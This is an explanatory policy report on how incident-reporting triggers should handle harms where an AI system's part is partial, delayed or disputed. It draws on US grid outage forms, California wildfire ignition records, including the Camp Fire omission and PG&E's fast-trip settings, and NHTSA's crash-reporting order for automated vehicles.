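# Designing reporting triggers for incidents where AI causation is ambiguous

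## What a reporting trigger is and how an AI system's part can be unclear

Mandatory incident reporting legally requires an organisation to tell a public authority when certain things go wrong. Banks report cyber attacks, utilities report large power cuts, and makers of medical devices report injuries to patients. The reporting trigger is the part of that requirement that sets which incidents an organisation must report, to whom, and by when.

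Legislators have begun to write triggers for artificial intelligence too. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", and New York has since adopted California's definition, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). These rules are harder to apply than a rule that covers only power cuts. A power cut is obvious, but whether software contributed to it may take months to establish, and the answer may be "partly" or may be disputed.

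### What the reports are for

People who argue for incident reporting mostly have early warning, learning or accountability in mind. (For the AI Act, the European Commission names early detection, accountability, quick action and public trust.)

For early warning, speed matters more than completeness. The Financial Stability Board's *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), written for the authorities that supervise banks, describes an incident that quickly grows into a crisis, so that the authority has to speak publicly to maintain confidence in the financial system. A thorough report a month later would come too late to help with that. In the Board's 2022 survey of its members, 96% of respondents wanted reports so they could understand or coordinate incidents across the whole sector, and 87% wanted them so they could manage the effects at particular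 firms.

Learning from an incident requires a finished investigation, reported in enough detail for outsiders to use. Aviation is the usual model. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how specialist teams investigate crashes for the US National Transportation Safety Board and publish their findings, and it credits such shared records with much of the long-term improvement in airline safety. Public databases of AI incidents use the same idea of a shared record, but they have no teams to investigate the incidents.

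Accountability means that the authority can see who was responsible and act on it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) counts the pressure this puts on developers as a benefit, because having to report failures gives them a reason to manage risks better. It also gives people a reason to keep quiet. The Financial Stability Board lists fear of reputational damage and of closer regulatory scrutiny among the causes of late reporting.

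These purposes conflict when a single rule has to serve all of them. Reports due within a few hours contain little to learn from, but requiring a full causal account means that no reports arrive for weeks, and the people who could write the account are often the ones repairing the fault. In a case the Board worked through, staff at a large international bank would have to telephone at least five authorities, issue 7 to 13 written reports, complete 12 to 14 initial forms and enter details in 5 to 9 online portals in the first 72 hours after a cyber incident.

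The Board's remedy is reporting in stages, with the organisation filing a short initial report based on incomplete facts and a final report after it has investigated. This eases the conflict over speed but does much less for the conflict over candour, because a company that fears blame will also fear it when filing the initial report.

Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on whether an AI incident report should contain enough information to work out the cause or only point to an incident that deserves a closer look. Anyone drafting a trigger has to choose between these purposes, because the choice determines how much the reporter must know before filing.

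### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has five parts. The harm threshold is the size or kind of harm at which an incident becomes reportable. The linking test is how closely the AI system, or whatever else the rule covers, must be connected to the harm. The other three parts are who must report, what they must know before the duty begins, and how long they then have. The table divides two rules into these parts. One is Singapore's notice to banks, which the Financial Stability Board reproduces, and the other is Article 73 of the AI Act, as the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains it.

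| Part | Singapore, banks | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Severe and widespread impact on operations, or a material impact on service to customers | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights |
| Linking test | A system malfunction or IT security incident has that impact | An incident or malfunction of the AI system leads to the harm, directly or indirectly |
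| Who reports | The bank | The provider of the AI system; the organisation using it must alert the provider, and takes over the duty if it cannot reach them |
| Knowledge | Discovery of the incident | Awareness of the serious incident |
| Deadline | 1 hour | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for most other cases |

Two caveats apply to the EU column. The rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Operators of electricity, gas and water networks already report disruptions under other EU laws, so the draft guidance limits the Article 73 duty for AI systems in those sectors to breaches of fundamental rights, which would mostly exclude ordinary blackouts.

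A complete scheme also has to specify what a report contains and who receives it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives these decisions the same weight as deciding which events to report and who reports them.

AI complicates the linking test more than the other four parts. The Financial Stability Board wants reporting criteria to be "cause-agnostic", meaning usable whatever the circumstances of the incident. Singapore's rule comes close, since any malfunction satisfies its linking test. Someone writing an AI rule has less room to do this, because only the involvement of AI distinguishes these incidents from other outages, fires and injuries.

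The choice of reporter matters nearly as much, because different parties know different things. A utility that sees an outage may know little about the model involved, while the model's developer may never hear of the outage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call this detection asymmetry in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They argue that for most types of AI incident, the early signs are visible almost only to developers, who have the least reason to report them. The people who could judge the harm cannot see the event that set it off. Their examples come from areas such as chatbots and cyber attacks. The argument does not fully apply to a control room, where the operator may well see more than the vendor does.

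The knowledge requirement can be very low. British banks must notify their supervisor immediately if they have information which "reasonably suggests" that a serious matter has occurred or may occur in the foreseeable future. A few financial authorities have no knowledge requirement and count the deadline from when the incident happens, so it can pass before anybody has noticed that there is something to report.

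### Reporting, attribution and liability

Three decisions that follow an incident are easily confused. The organisation decides early whether to report the incident, based on whatever it knows at the time. Attribution is the later judgement of what part the AI system played. Liability is the question of who must pay or face a penalty, which a court or regulator decides under separate legal rules.

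In a hypothetical case, a utility reports that an AI switching tool was in use when a substation failed. Four months later, its engineers conclude that the tool prolonged the outage but did not start it. Two years after that, a court finds that the vendor owes nothing because the contract left the final decision to the operator. These findings don't contradict each other, and the utility was right to file the initial report.

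The Commission's draft form for Article 73, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), ends with a statement that filing is not a conclusion that the AI system failed or that it "caused or contributed to" the alleged incident. The form also offers two kinds of final report, one for incidents that proved reportable and one for those that did not, with a space for the reasons. A provider can therefore report a suspicion and later withdraw it on the record. General-purpose models have a separate form, and *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that the Commission does not treat those reports as admissions of wrongdoing either.

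Such statements probably help, but the separation is hard to maintain in practice. A journalist or an injured person's lawyer who obtains the report will still read it for what it suggests about fault.

### Partial, delayed and disputed causes

An AI system's part in an incident can be unclear in at least three ways.

- **Partial:** a control-room operator accepts an AI system's switching recommendation on a network where someone has also set a protective relay wrongly, and a district loses power.
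- **Delayed:** an image model that checks photographs of trees near power lines passes a dying tree, and months later one of its limbs starts a fire.
- **Disputed:** after a failure, a company blames user error while others blame the company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself.

More investigation helps with some of these cases but not others. In the switching case, the engineers may learn exactly what happened, down to the second, and still have no single cause to report, because the recommendation and the relay both mattered. The drafter has to decide how large a part the AI system must have played to trigger a report.

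In the tree example, evidence can be lost over time. The crew at the fire sees a broken limb and a burnt conductor, and has no reason to think of a photograph from the previous spring. By then the vendor may have updated the model or overwritten the logs. Until providers have informed the authorities, Article 73 forbids them from altering the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. But this protection begins only with the incident, so it doesn't cover changes made in the months between the photograph and the fire.

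When an AI system's part in an incident is disputed, the evidence may be held by a party with an interest in the answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an outsider would need to judge: the agent's activity logs, details of the system, and information about the tools it could use. The public incident databases hold none of these. They depend on press reports and voluntary submissions, so a reader often has the company's and the critics' versions and no way to choose between them.

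An AI system's role in a single incident can be unclear in more than one way. If a human inspector also walked past the dying tree, the system's role in the fire is partial as well as delayed, and the utility and its software vendor will very likely dispute it.

### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a trigger works. Recall is the share of incidents involving AI that the trigger causes organisations to report. Precision is the share of filed reports in which the AI system was actually involved.

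recall = reports with real AI involvement ÷ all incidents with real AI involvement

precision = reports with real AI involvement ÷ all reports

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they decide which patients to count as cases of a disease. Their term for recall is "sensitivity," and their term for precision is "predictive value positive."

Suppose a region has 200 large outages in a year, and an AI system actually played a part in 20 of them. These figures and those below are invented for illustration.

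| The utility must report when | Reports | With real AI involvement | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its engineers have confirmed the AI system's part | 6 | 5 | 25% | 83% |
| the AI system may have contributed | 60 | 18 | 90% | 30% |
| the AI system was in use at the time | 150 | 20 | 100% | 13% |

Each looser rule adds outages with weaker evidence, and the AI system is involved in a smaller share of these, so recall usually rises and precision falls. A utility that records every AI recommendation and what the operator did with it can improve both, because it can better tell which outages involved the AI system.

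Public health has examples of case definitions that miss most true cases and of others that flag many false ones. *Tracking the Prevalence of FAS*, a work on counting cases of fetal alcohol syndrome, cites a study of birth defects from the acne drug isotretinoin, in which the case definition with the highest precision found only about 16% of the true cases. *SARS Surveillance during Emergency Public Health Response, United States, March–July 2003* describes a search with much lower precision. Laboratories obtained definitive results for 214 suspect and probable patients and confirmed the virus in 8 of them, a precision of under 4%. That may be acceptable when a dangerous disease is new. Nobody could calculate the recall of the whole system, because laboratories tested only the patients it had already flagged. The recall of an AI trigger will be unknown for the same reason if nobody investigates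 unreported incidents.

These figures depend on more than the wording of a rule. *Reliability of case definitions for public health surveillance* (Krause, Brodhun and colleagues, 2006) compared German health departments' answers on 68 sample cases with those of an expert panel. Using the same written definitions, the departments reached a recall of 90.0% and a precision of 76.6%. Those definitions were based on symptoms and test results. "Contributed to by an AI system" is a vaguer criterion, so utilities are unlikely to do better.

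One argument for requiring proof that an AI system caused an incident is that false alarms cost money to investigate, and an authority with many empty reports may overlook the one that matters. Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, interprets the Act's general rule as requiring a report once someone has established a causal link. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a likely link is enough.

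A trigger that requires proof of cause misses the cases where the cause is hard to prove. Regulators receive reports of obvious failures but not of the partial, delayed and disputed cases, and will conclude from their files that AI systems fail mainly in obvious ways. Gomez and colleagues encountered such a case when they tested criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The first question in the criteria is whether AI was a causal factor. One test case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in it, and the outcome was "discard".

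Proof also tends to come from the investigation that a report prompts. If companies must report only once there is proof, a company that doesn't examine its logs may never have to report anything.

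## What outage and ignition records catch and miss

Electric utilities in the United States have reported large power cuts to the federal government since the late 1970s, and California's three largest utilities have reported fires involving their equipment since 2014. Neither scheme was designed with AI in mind, but both are useful to someone drafting an AI trigger because researchers and auditors have compared them with other records and found what is missing. If an AI system contributes to a blackout or a wildfire, a regulator will probably first learn of the incident through a scheme like these.

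### The federal outage form

The US outage record comes from the Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, known as DOE-417 (formerly OE-417). Utilities and the organisations that balance regional supply and demand must file this form when an event meets any of 27 criteria. The table lists the main criteria from the version that runs until May 2027.

| Deadline | Main criteria |
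|---|---|
| 1 hour | Shutdown of an entire transmission or distribution system; uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts or more for at least 15 minutes; deliberate cuts of 100 megawatts or more in an emergency; a cyber event that interrupts operations, or a physical attack with major effects |
| 6 hours | More than 50,000 customers without service for an hour or more; a physical attack, cyber event or fuel shortage that could affect reliability |
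| End of the next calendar day | An attempt to break into important control systems |
| 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later | Complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for 30 minutes; unexpected loss of three or more major transmission facilities in one disturbance; loss of 500 megawatts or more from solar, wind or battery plants for over 30 minutes |
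| 72 hours | Final report on any of these |

Most of the criteria are based on what happened to the grid, regardless of cause. If an AI system helps to black out a city, the utility has to report the blackout whether or not anyone suspects the software. The Financial Stability Board recommends this "cause-agnostic" approach for banks. Under it, the record should include any AI-related outage that is large enough.

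Whether a near miss is reportable depends partly on its cause. A cyber event that could have affected reliability is reportable within six hours, even if no customer lost power. But if an operator catches a bad recommendation from a utility's own AI system at the last moment, the incident is reportable only if its effects meet one of the other criteria.

### No box for software

The filer also ticks a box for each cause that applies, so the form can record an outage with several causes, such as a storm followed by an operator's mistake. The choices include physical attack, vandalism, theft, suspicious activity, cyber event, fuel shortage, generator failure, transmission equipment failure, substation failure, weather, operator action, other and unknown. The form has no box for a software fault or for AI.

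In its instructions, the U.S. Department of Energy defines a "cyber event" as a disruption that comes from unauthorised access, and describes both of its sub-boxes as cyber-attacks. The category therefore doesn't cover a wrong answer from a utility's own forecasting model.

The instructions also set different standards of certainty for different causes. A filer can tick "physical attack" on suspicion. "Operator action" applies when the disruption "is attributable to" something an operator did, and "other" is for a known cause that is not on the list. A utility can therefore record suspected sabotage at once but should list a suspected software fault as "unknown" until somebody confirms it. Anyone adding AI to such a list has to decide how sure the filer must be, and using the same standard for every cause would probably be wise.

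Suppose that, in the control-room case from the previous section, 60,000 customers lose power for two hours. The utility must report the outage within six hours because of the number of customers affected. Its staff tick "operator action" because an operator accepted the switching recommendation, and they may also tick the box for a substation failure. The AI system appears in the report only if somebody mentions it in the comments or the closing narrative. The comments are public, but the department can withhold the narrative if it contains trade secrets or sensitive grid details. A researcher who later searched the public record for outages involving AI could well find only an operator's error.

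Adding a box about AI would be an ordinary revision. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Supporting Statement for Survey Request* (2024) describes the latest revision, which added boxes for arson, explosives, gunfire and drones. The agency expected about 400 reports a year. If a question about AI took one extra minute per report, utilities nationwide would spend a total of under seven hours a year answering it, not counting training.

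The harder problem is that the person filling in the form may not know the answer. Control-room staff know they followed a recommendation on a screen, but may not know that a machine-learning model produced the load forecast behind it. Storms add to the difficulty. Weather and natural disasters accounted for 43% of reports in 2020, 40% in 2021 and 24% in 2022, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. An AI system that assigns repair crews could lengthen a storm outage by hours, and the storm would still seem to explain the whole outage.

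### Two records of the same outages

Nobody has a complete list of US outages to check the federal record against. *Understanding Bulk Power Reliability* (2012), by Fisher, Eto and LaCommare of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared the federal record with another incomplete list. That list came from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry body that sets reliability standards, which has collected its own disturbance reports since 1984.

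They studied the years 2000 to 2009, except 2008, for which NERC had released no data. They first paired reports that had the same start date and the same utility or location, then compared seven details: the date and time the outage began, the date and time power returned, the utility, the number of customers and the amount of load lost. If any of these differed, they called the pair a "match with differences". Finally, they kept only events that cut off at least 50,000 customers or 300 megawatts according to either list.

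Some of the differences look like typing errors. For one outage, NERC recorded 8,110 affected customers and the department recorded 88,110. In other pairs of records, the start times were 12 hours apart, probably because someone misread a 24-hour clock.

Each dataset also missed some outages entirely. The worst year was 2004, when the department's data lacked 34 events and NERC's lacked 12. The two bodies had somewhat different criteria then, so 2009 is a fairer test. By that year, utilities had to send NERC every event they reported to the department. Of the 34 known large outages in 2009, 22 were in both lists, three were only in NERC's and nine were only in the department's. The department therefore had 91% of them and NERC had 74%. The true shares are lower if some outages reached neither list, and the overlap between the lists can help estimate how many both missed.

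These gaps carry over into the statistics that engineers use to judge a grid. Two of the most common are averages over all customers:

interruptions per customer = customers interrupted ÷ customers served

minutes without power per customer = total customer-minutes of interruption ÷ customers served

Fisher and colleagues calculated outage frequency and duration for each year from both the department's list and NERC's. The frequency figures differed by up to 54% and the duration figures by up to 192%. The department's data gave the higher value in some years and NERC's in others, so a researcher could not resolve the differences by treating one list as more complete.

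The duration figures are also weak because utilities reconnect customers in stages. The reports show when an outage began and ended, but not how many customers regained power at each stage, so the researchers had to assume a restoration pattern. One of their formulas multiplies customers by minutes and divides by 2, while the other divides the same product by about 4.6. For a hypothetical outage affecting 100,000 customers and lasting ten hours, the first gives 30 million customer-minutes and the second about 13 million. A drafter who wants a harm threshold in customer-hours would need utilities to also report how many customers they reconnected and when.

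### What changes after an investigation

The reports disagree partly because utilities write them while they are still restoring power. Fisher and colleagues compared the emergency reports for 13 events from 2000 to 2002 with detailed analyses that NERC's specialists made later. They found revisions in every event. For a short circuit in January 2001, the number of customers affected was revised from 234,000 to 284,671, an increase of 22%. Start times shifted by up to 31 minutes. One restoration time shifted by 147 minutes, which changed the length of that outage by 67%.

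Thirteen events is a small sample, and they may have been unusually complicated because NERC had picked them for detailed study. Even so, first-day statements about AI will very likely need more correction than first-day customer numbers. A utility can count customers and minutes, but judging whether an AI recommendation prolonged an outage usually requires logs and a comparison with what the operator would otherwise have done.

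To avoid slowing down the emergency reports, the researchers proposed a second, compulsory "archival" report, due some weeks later, when there has been time to investigate. NERC already allowed 60 days for its final reports, while the department allowed 48 hours (since extended to 72).

Outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison with newer data. Since 2009, NERC has not publicly released the disturbance reports it collects, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. The measurements of the gaps are therefore well over a decade old, and online filing may have reduced some of the gaps since then.

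Counts can also jump because the reporting rules have changed, even when the grid has not. In the 1990s the federal government extended the duty to report to municipal utilities and cooperatives, which raised the number of organisations covered from about 50 to about 200. The department's staff noticed another large increase in reports after NERC made its own reporting compulsory in 2007. Fisher and colleagues list several papers that used NERC's data to argue that blackouts were becoming more frequent, but did not account for the possibility that utilities had become better at reporting them. People are likely to misread AI incident counts in the same way, because reports will rise steeply in the first years of any new rule and again whenever a regulator widens the definition of an AI system.

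### Small outages and blank fields

Chinthavali and Tansakul (2024), in *Feedback on the Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report, OE-417*, found many of the same faults more than a decade later. Their review for Oak Ridge National Laboratory drew on earlier studies and on comments from researchers who use the data. In some reports, filers had left the fields for customers affected and demand lost blank. Some outages were recorded as ending before they began. Utilities were not required to correct their reports after an investigation.

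Chinthavali and Tansakul's main complaint about the criteria was that a single national cut-off of 50,000 customers leaves out many smaller outages that matter locally. The form requires small utilities to report the loss of 200 megawatts instead of 300, and it covers a complete shutdown however few customers are affected. But a utility can leave 10,000 people without power for a week and not have to report it under the customer criterion. They recommended adding outages that last two days or more, even when these affect relatively few people. They also wanted the department to specify the area over which a utility counts its losses, which each utility currently decides for itself.

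Other data can fill part of the gap. EAGLE-I, a system that Oak Ridge runs, uses utilities' public outage maps to total the customers without power in each county. It picks up outages far below the federal threshold, and nobody has to decide that an event is worth reporting. Its coverage depends on which utilities publish a map and whether the map keeps working during a storm. It also doesn't record why customers lost power, so it could show that outages had become more common in a county where a utility had installed an AI controller, but not whether the controller caused them.

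Chinthavali and Tansakul also criticized the cause boxes. They suggested standard entries such as transformer failure, tree contact, vehicle accident and animal contact, with free text only for filers who choose "other". Standard entries would make the record much easier to search. However, none of their examples involves software, and restricting free text would remove one of the few places where a filer can now mention it. They also suggested a way to mark cyber incidents, which they believe utilities underreport, though they cite only an industry blog for that belief.

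### California's one-metre rule

California's record of power-line fires has a far lower threshold. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the state's investor-owned utilities, and CPUC's *Wildfire and Wildfire Safety* lists three criteria, all of which a fire must meet:

- It was self-propagating and burned something other than electrical or communication equipment.
- It travelled more than one metre from the point of ignition.
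- The utility knows that it happened.

The utility needs to know only that the fire happened, not what caused it, so it can't delay a report because it is still investigating. The low threshold brings in many fires. The California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (2022) counted 3,550 that the three largest utilities had reported for 2015 to 2020. That is about 590 a year, while the federal outage form brings in fewer than 400 reports a year nationwide.

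Some ignitions still fall below the state's reporting criteria. In internal emails from July 2021, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E, 2021), the utility with the most power lines in the state's high-risk areas, told its staff each day about new ignitions. One came from an overloaded transformer and spread less than a metre. Another burned only the company's own equipment. Neither met the criteria, but each was the kind of failure that could have started a larger fire on a drier or windier day. The company had already recorded both, so a regulator that wanted reports of near misses would not have to ask utilities to collect anything new.

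The required link between the fire and the utility is also loose. PG&E's *Fire Incident Enhanced Ignition Analysis Procedure* (2025) tells staff to include all fires "associated with" its facilities, even where the cause is under investigation or disputed. Staff leave out fires that started elsewhere and spread to the company's equipment. The procedure's findings are not admissions of cause or liability. This is an attractive model for AI incidents because a possible connection is enough to get an event into the data.

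Later steps in the same procedure depend much more on a first guess at the cause. PG&E examines reportable fires in high-risk areas more closely, except those where staff think a vehicle, an animal or a balloon touched the line. This saves effort on familiar accidents, but it also means that an early and possibly mistaken opinion can rule out the investigation that would have corrected it. A fire started by the dying tree from the previous section would get more scrutiny, because the procedure requires a separate report on every vegetation fire and a patrol to look for similar trees nearby. Staff would then discover the image model's role only if someone looked up the tree's last inspection and asked whether a person or the model had passed it.

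### The Camp Fire

The ignition data omitted the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise in November 2018. The California State Auditor noticed the omission while mapping the 3,550 reported fires. A CPUC manager told the auditor that PG&E had left the fire out of its 2018 report because the investigation was still open when the company submitted the data. The fire was still missing when the auditor published its findings in March 2022, more than three years after it happened.

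The regulator, the CPUC, already knew about the fire. It lists an emergency report from PG&E dated 8 November 2018, the day the fire started, and a second one eight days later. The early warning therefore worked, and the failure was in the record people later use to study the causes of fires.

The written criteria do not explain the omission. PG&E's instruction about disputed causes dates from 2025, so it cannot show what the company told its staff at the time. But PG&E's *2020 Wildfire Safety Plan* (2020) describes its reports for 2015 to 2018 as covering fires that "may be associated" with its facilities, which plainly fits the Camp Fire. For that plan, the company also added fires that were missing from its reports to the regulator but that Cal Fire, the state's fire agency, had attributed to its equipment. This was sensible, but it worked only for fires on which another agency had already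 reached a conclusion.

Including the missing fire would have raised the total of 3,550 by only about 0.03%, but omitting it left out an enormous amount of harm. An average calculated from this data, such as the typical damage per ignition, would have looked precise but been badly wrong. The fires most likely to go missing in this way also involve the most lawyers and the longest investigations.

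After the auditor raised the matter, the CPUC said it would work with PG&E to obtain amended data. The CPUC now offers a file labelled "2014-2020 audit data" alongside PG&E's yearly files, but has no such file for the other utilities. The CPUC does not explain which fires the file added or changed, so someone who downloaded the original 2018 file would have to compare the two line by line. Corrections to an AI incident record should include a date and a reason for each change.

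Waiting for certainty could take much longer than three years. In August 2026 the CPUC was still considering a draft, *Resolution SED-13* (2026), that would settle the enforcement case over the 2022 Mosquito Fire. According to the CPUC document's table of contents, the investigators' report on that fire also lists a violation for late initial notification, so even the fast channel is not wholly dependable.

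### When an automatic control moves harm to another record

An accurate record can still mislead if a new control reduces one kind of harm and increases another. One example is PG&E's "fast-trip" settings, a change to how its automatic switches are set. They don't use AI, but an AI controller could have the same effect.

When a branch touches a power line, current surges and a switch called a recloser cuts the power. Normally the recloser turns the power back on after a moment, in case the branch has fallen clear. If the fault is still there, it cuts the power again, and after a set number of attempts it leaves the line off. This prevents a long outage over a temporary fault, but the delay before each cut can allow sparks. In July 2021 PG&E changed the settings on 11,500 miles of line in high-risk areas to cut the power faster. With the new settings, a line can shut off within a tenth of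 a second, according to PG&E (2024).

The company told the California State Auditor that ignitions in high-risk areas fell by about 46% compared with the previous three-year average. From late July to early November 2021, the same settings led to nearly 600 unplanned outages affecting more than 650,000 customers. These outages came without warning and lasted more than 17.5 hours per customer on average. The CPUC pointed out that they could threaten the lives of people who depend on electrical medical equipment.

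The ignition record alone would show a clear success. The federal outage record would probably show little of the disruption, because the average outage affected only a little over 1,000 customers, about 2% of the 50,000 that makes an outage reportable on DOE-417. Yet the outages added up to roughly 11 million customer-hours without power, equivalent to more than 220 outages of the minimum reportable size, 50,000 customers for an hour.

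State rules also had a gap for fast-trip outages. When a California utility deliberately shuts off power ahead of a windstorm, it must send the CPUC a report within ten days describing any wind damage to the lines. The California State Auditor read 15 of these reports and found that 11 described damage that might have started a fire if the power had been on, so the reports are a useful record of near misses. A new law required utilities to identify the circuits that lose power most often, but the state's wildfire safety office decided that fast-trip outages were not shutoffs under that law. Utilities therefore did not have to list the circuits where these outages kept happening. The auditor suspected that some of the recent decline in planned shutoffs was related to these unplanned outages replacing them.

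How much the settings reduced fires is less certain than the outage figures. PG&E has published several percentages that seem to conflict:

| Year | Reported fall in ignitions | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46% | High-risk areas |
| 2021 | 80% | The circuits with the new settings |
| 2022 | More than 68% | Lines with the settings in high-risk areas |
| 2023 | 72% | Lines with the settings in high-risk areas |

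The 46% figure comes from the auditor, the 80% from PG&E (2022), the 68% from a company statement published by NBC Bay Area, and the 72% from PG&E (2024). The two figures for 2021 can both be right, because the first covers a wider area than the second. All four compare one year with an earlier average, so they also reflect weather, tree-trimming and other repairs. The CPUC was still evaluating how well the settings worked and how they affected customers. The size and persistence of the figures make a large reduction seem likely, but no one has isolated how much of it the settings caused.

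In this case, customers complained about the outages, the CPUC questioned PG&E, and the wildfire safety office added the settings to its planning guidelines for 2022. It helped that the change had a name and a start date, and that PG&E could tell which outages the change had caused. An AI controller that adjusts its own settings from hour to hour would have none of these advantages unless its operator logged each adjustment.

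### Drafting an AI trigger around these gaps

The simplest option would be to add an AI box to DOE-417 and an AI column to California's ignition data. This would be cheap, and utilities already know the deadlines. It would also bring AI incidents into a record that, judging by the 2009 comparison, covers most large outages. But the existing size cut-offs would still apply. An AI controller that behaved like the fast-trip settings could cause hundreds of outages in a season, and if each was of average size, none would require a federal report. California's experience suggests that a much lower threshold is workable where a few large companies do the reporting and each entry is short. It is less clear whether hundreds of small utilities could manage the same.

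Short deadlines are less of a problem if the early report covers only what people can know by then. Within six hours, control room staff can normally say which AI system was running, what it recommended, whether the operator followed the recommendation and whether anyone has saved the logs. They usually cannot say how much difference the recommendation made. If the initial form requires an answer, they will guess or leave the field blank, as staff have done with customer numbers. The 72-hour final report on DOE-417 is also due too soon to answer most questions about causes, so an AI rule would need a later report of the kind that Fisher and colleagues proposed.

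The form also needs an answer between yes and no. If the only choices are "AI caused this" and "AI did not cause this", a careful engineer will choose neither, and the event will end up under "operator action" or "unknown". A third choice, such as "in use, part not yet known", would let researchers find the event later. It would also produce many entries where the AI system turns out to be irrelevant. That loss of precision is a real drawback, but a small one if the utility is already filing a report about the outage.

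Reporting rules should take the most care to capture disputed cases, because leaving them out biases the record. If a record includes small fires with obvious causes but omits large ones until they have been investigated, it will make a technology look safer than it is. This bias could be worse for AI, where one side in the dispute may hold all the logs. A one-line entry with the date, the place, the estimated harm and the words "cause under investigation" would have kept the Camp Fire in the 2018 data without making any finding against PG&E. The regulator should also routinely compare the yearly file with the emergency notices, which could have exposed the gap years before the auditor did.

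## What crash and medical device records catch and miss

A federal record already includes thousands of American car crashes, roughly on the basis that an automated system was in use, before anyone has decided what part it played. Medical device makers must report a death or injury when they have reason to suspect their product, so the company with the most to lose makes the first judgement. Many AI systems fall under one of these two rules, and both records have well-documented gaps.

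### Thirty seconds before a crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The order applies to automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all of the driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver has to watch the road throughout.

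Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the crash had one of the listed outcomes. This is a presence test, so the company doesn't have to find that the system caused anything.

| Deadline | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
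|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death; anyone taken to hospital; a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user; an air bag deployment; a vehicle towed away | The same, except for towing |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

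Under its definitions, the order covers more crashes than the table suggests. A system counts as engaged even if the driver tried to switch it on and it didn't turn on. The person taken to hospital may have been in another car. A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and it can't delay reporting until it has verified the facts.

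Causation matters in one case, when the automated vehicle touched nothing. The vehicle still counts as involved if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed to another vehicle's collision, or if someone alleges that it did. Without this clause, an operator would not have to report a crash in which its robotaxi braked for no reason and two cars behind it hit each other.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the 30-second window allows for the handover between the system and the driver, and for drivers who are unsure whether they or the system is in control. If the order covered only systems that were on at the moment of impact, a crash would not be recorded if the system had switched off two seconds earlier. Carmakers have asked for a 5-second window, which an international vehicle regulation already uses.

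Under an older NHTSA scheme, manufacturers filed quarterly reports of deaths and injuries, but had to report a death only if a third party had claimed or alleged a defect. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes this as inadequate for automated vehicles because many crashes never appeared, the reports didn't identify which vehicles had automation, and they came too late for investigators to examine the scene. A bereaved family may not know that a driver assistance system was on, so it can't allege that the system was defective.

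### What changed in 2025

The third version of the order took effect in June 2025 and reduced the reporting load. Under the previous version, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital case or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and had to update that report within ten days. They now have five days and need to update the report only when they have new information for certain fields. NHTSA found that its staff often didn't follow up for several days, and that companies usually contacted it directly about the most serious crashes. The one-day deadline had kept company staff on call every weekend for little benefit.

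The amendment also removed towing from the Level 2 criteria, added the $1,000 threshold for automated vehicles, and ended most duplicate reports of the same crash. Companies with nothing to report no longer have to say so every month. NHTSA estimates the annual burden at 19,208 hours, down from 31,319.

Some of the data the agency gave up was probably of little value. The new property-damage limits mainly remove crashes in which another driver hit a stationary automated car, and NHTSA says it could seldom act on reports of such minor collisions. But crash counts from before and after the change aren't comparable, because the records will show fewer minor crashes per robotaxi in 2026 than in 2024 even if the robotaxis drive exactly as before.

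The order expires in April 2028, three years after it was issued. Federal agencies also need approval from the White House budget office to collect this kind of information, and in May 2026 NHTSA announced that it was asking to extend that approval for another three years. It had received fourteen comments on the plan and kept the order unchanged. The agency also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, but it had not published a proposed text as of May 2026.

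### A company can report only what it knows about

Robotaxi operators monitor their fleets closely, so they usually learn of a crash at once. Level 2 systems are in privately owned cars, and the manufacturer may find out only if the car transmits data or the owner calls. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with good data links may report more crashes than its competitors for that reason alone.

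The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents but does not regulate carmakers. According to its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. Nine carmakers filed fewer than 10 each. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data the car sent back. For all the other companies together, the figure works out to about a quarter.

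Tesla's systems may well crash more often, or its owners may use them more. But more than half of the 2023 models from nine other large carmakers had the equipment for Level 2 driving, so the NTSB doubted that differences in the systems could explain such a gap. It concluded that companies probably underreport Level 2 crashes, though nobody has estimated by how much.

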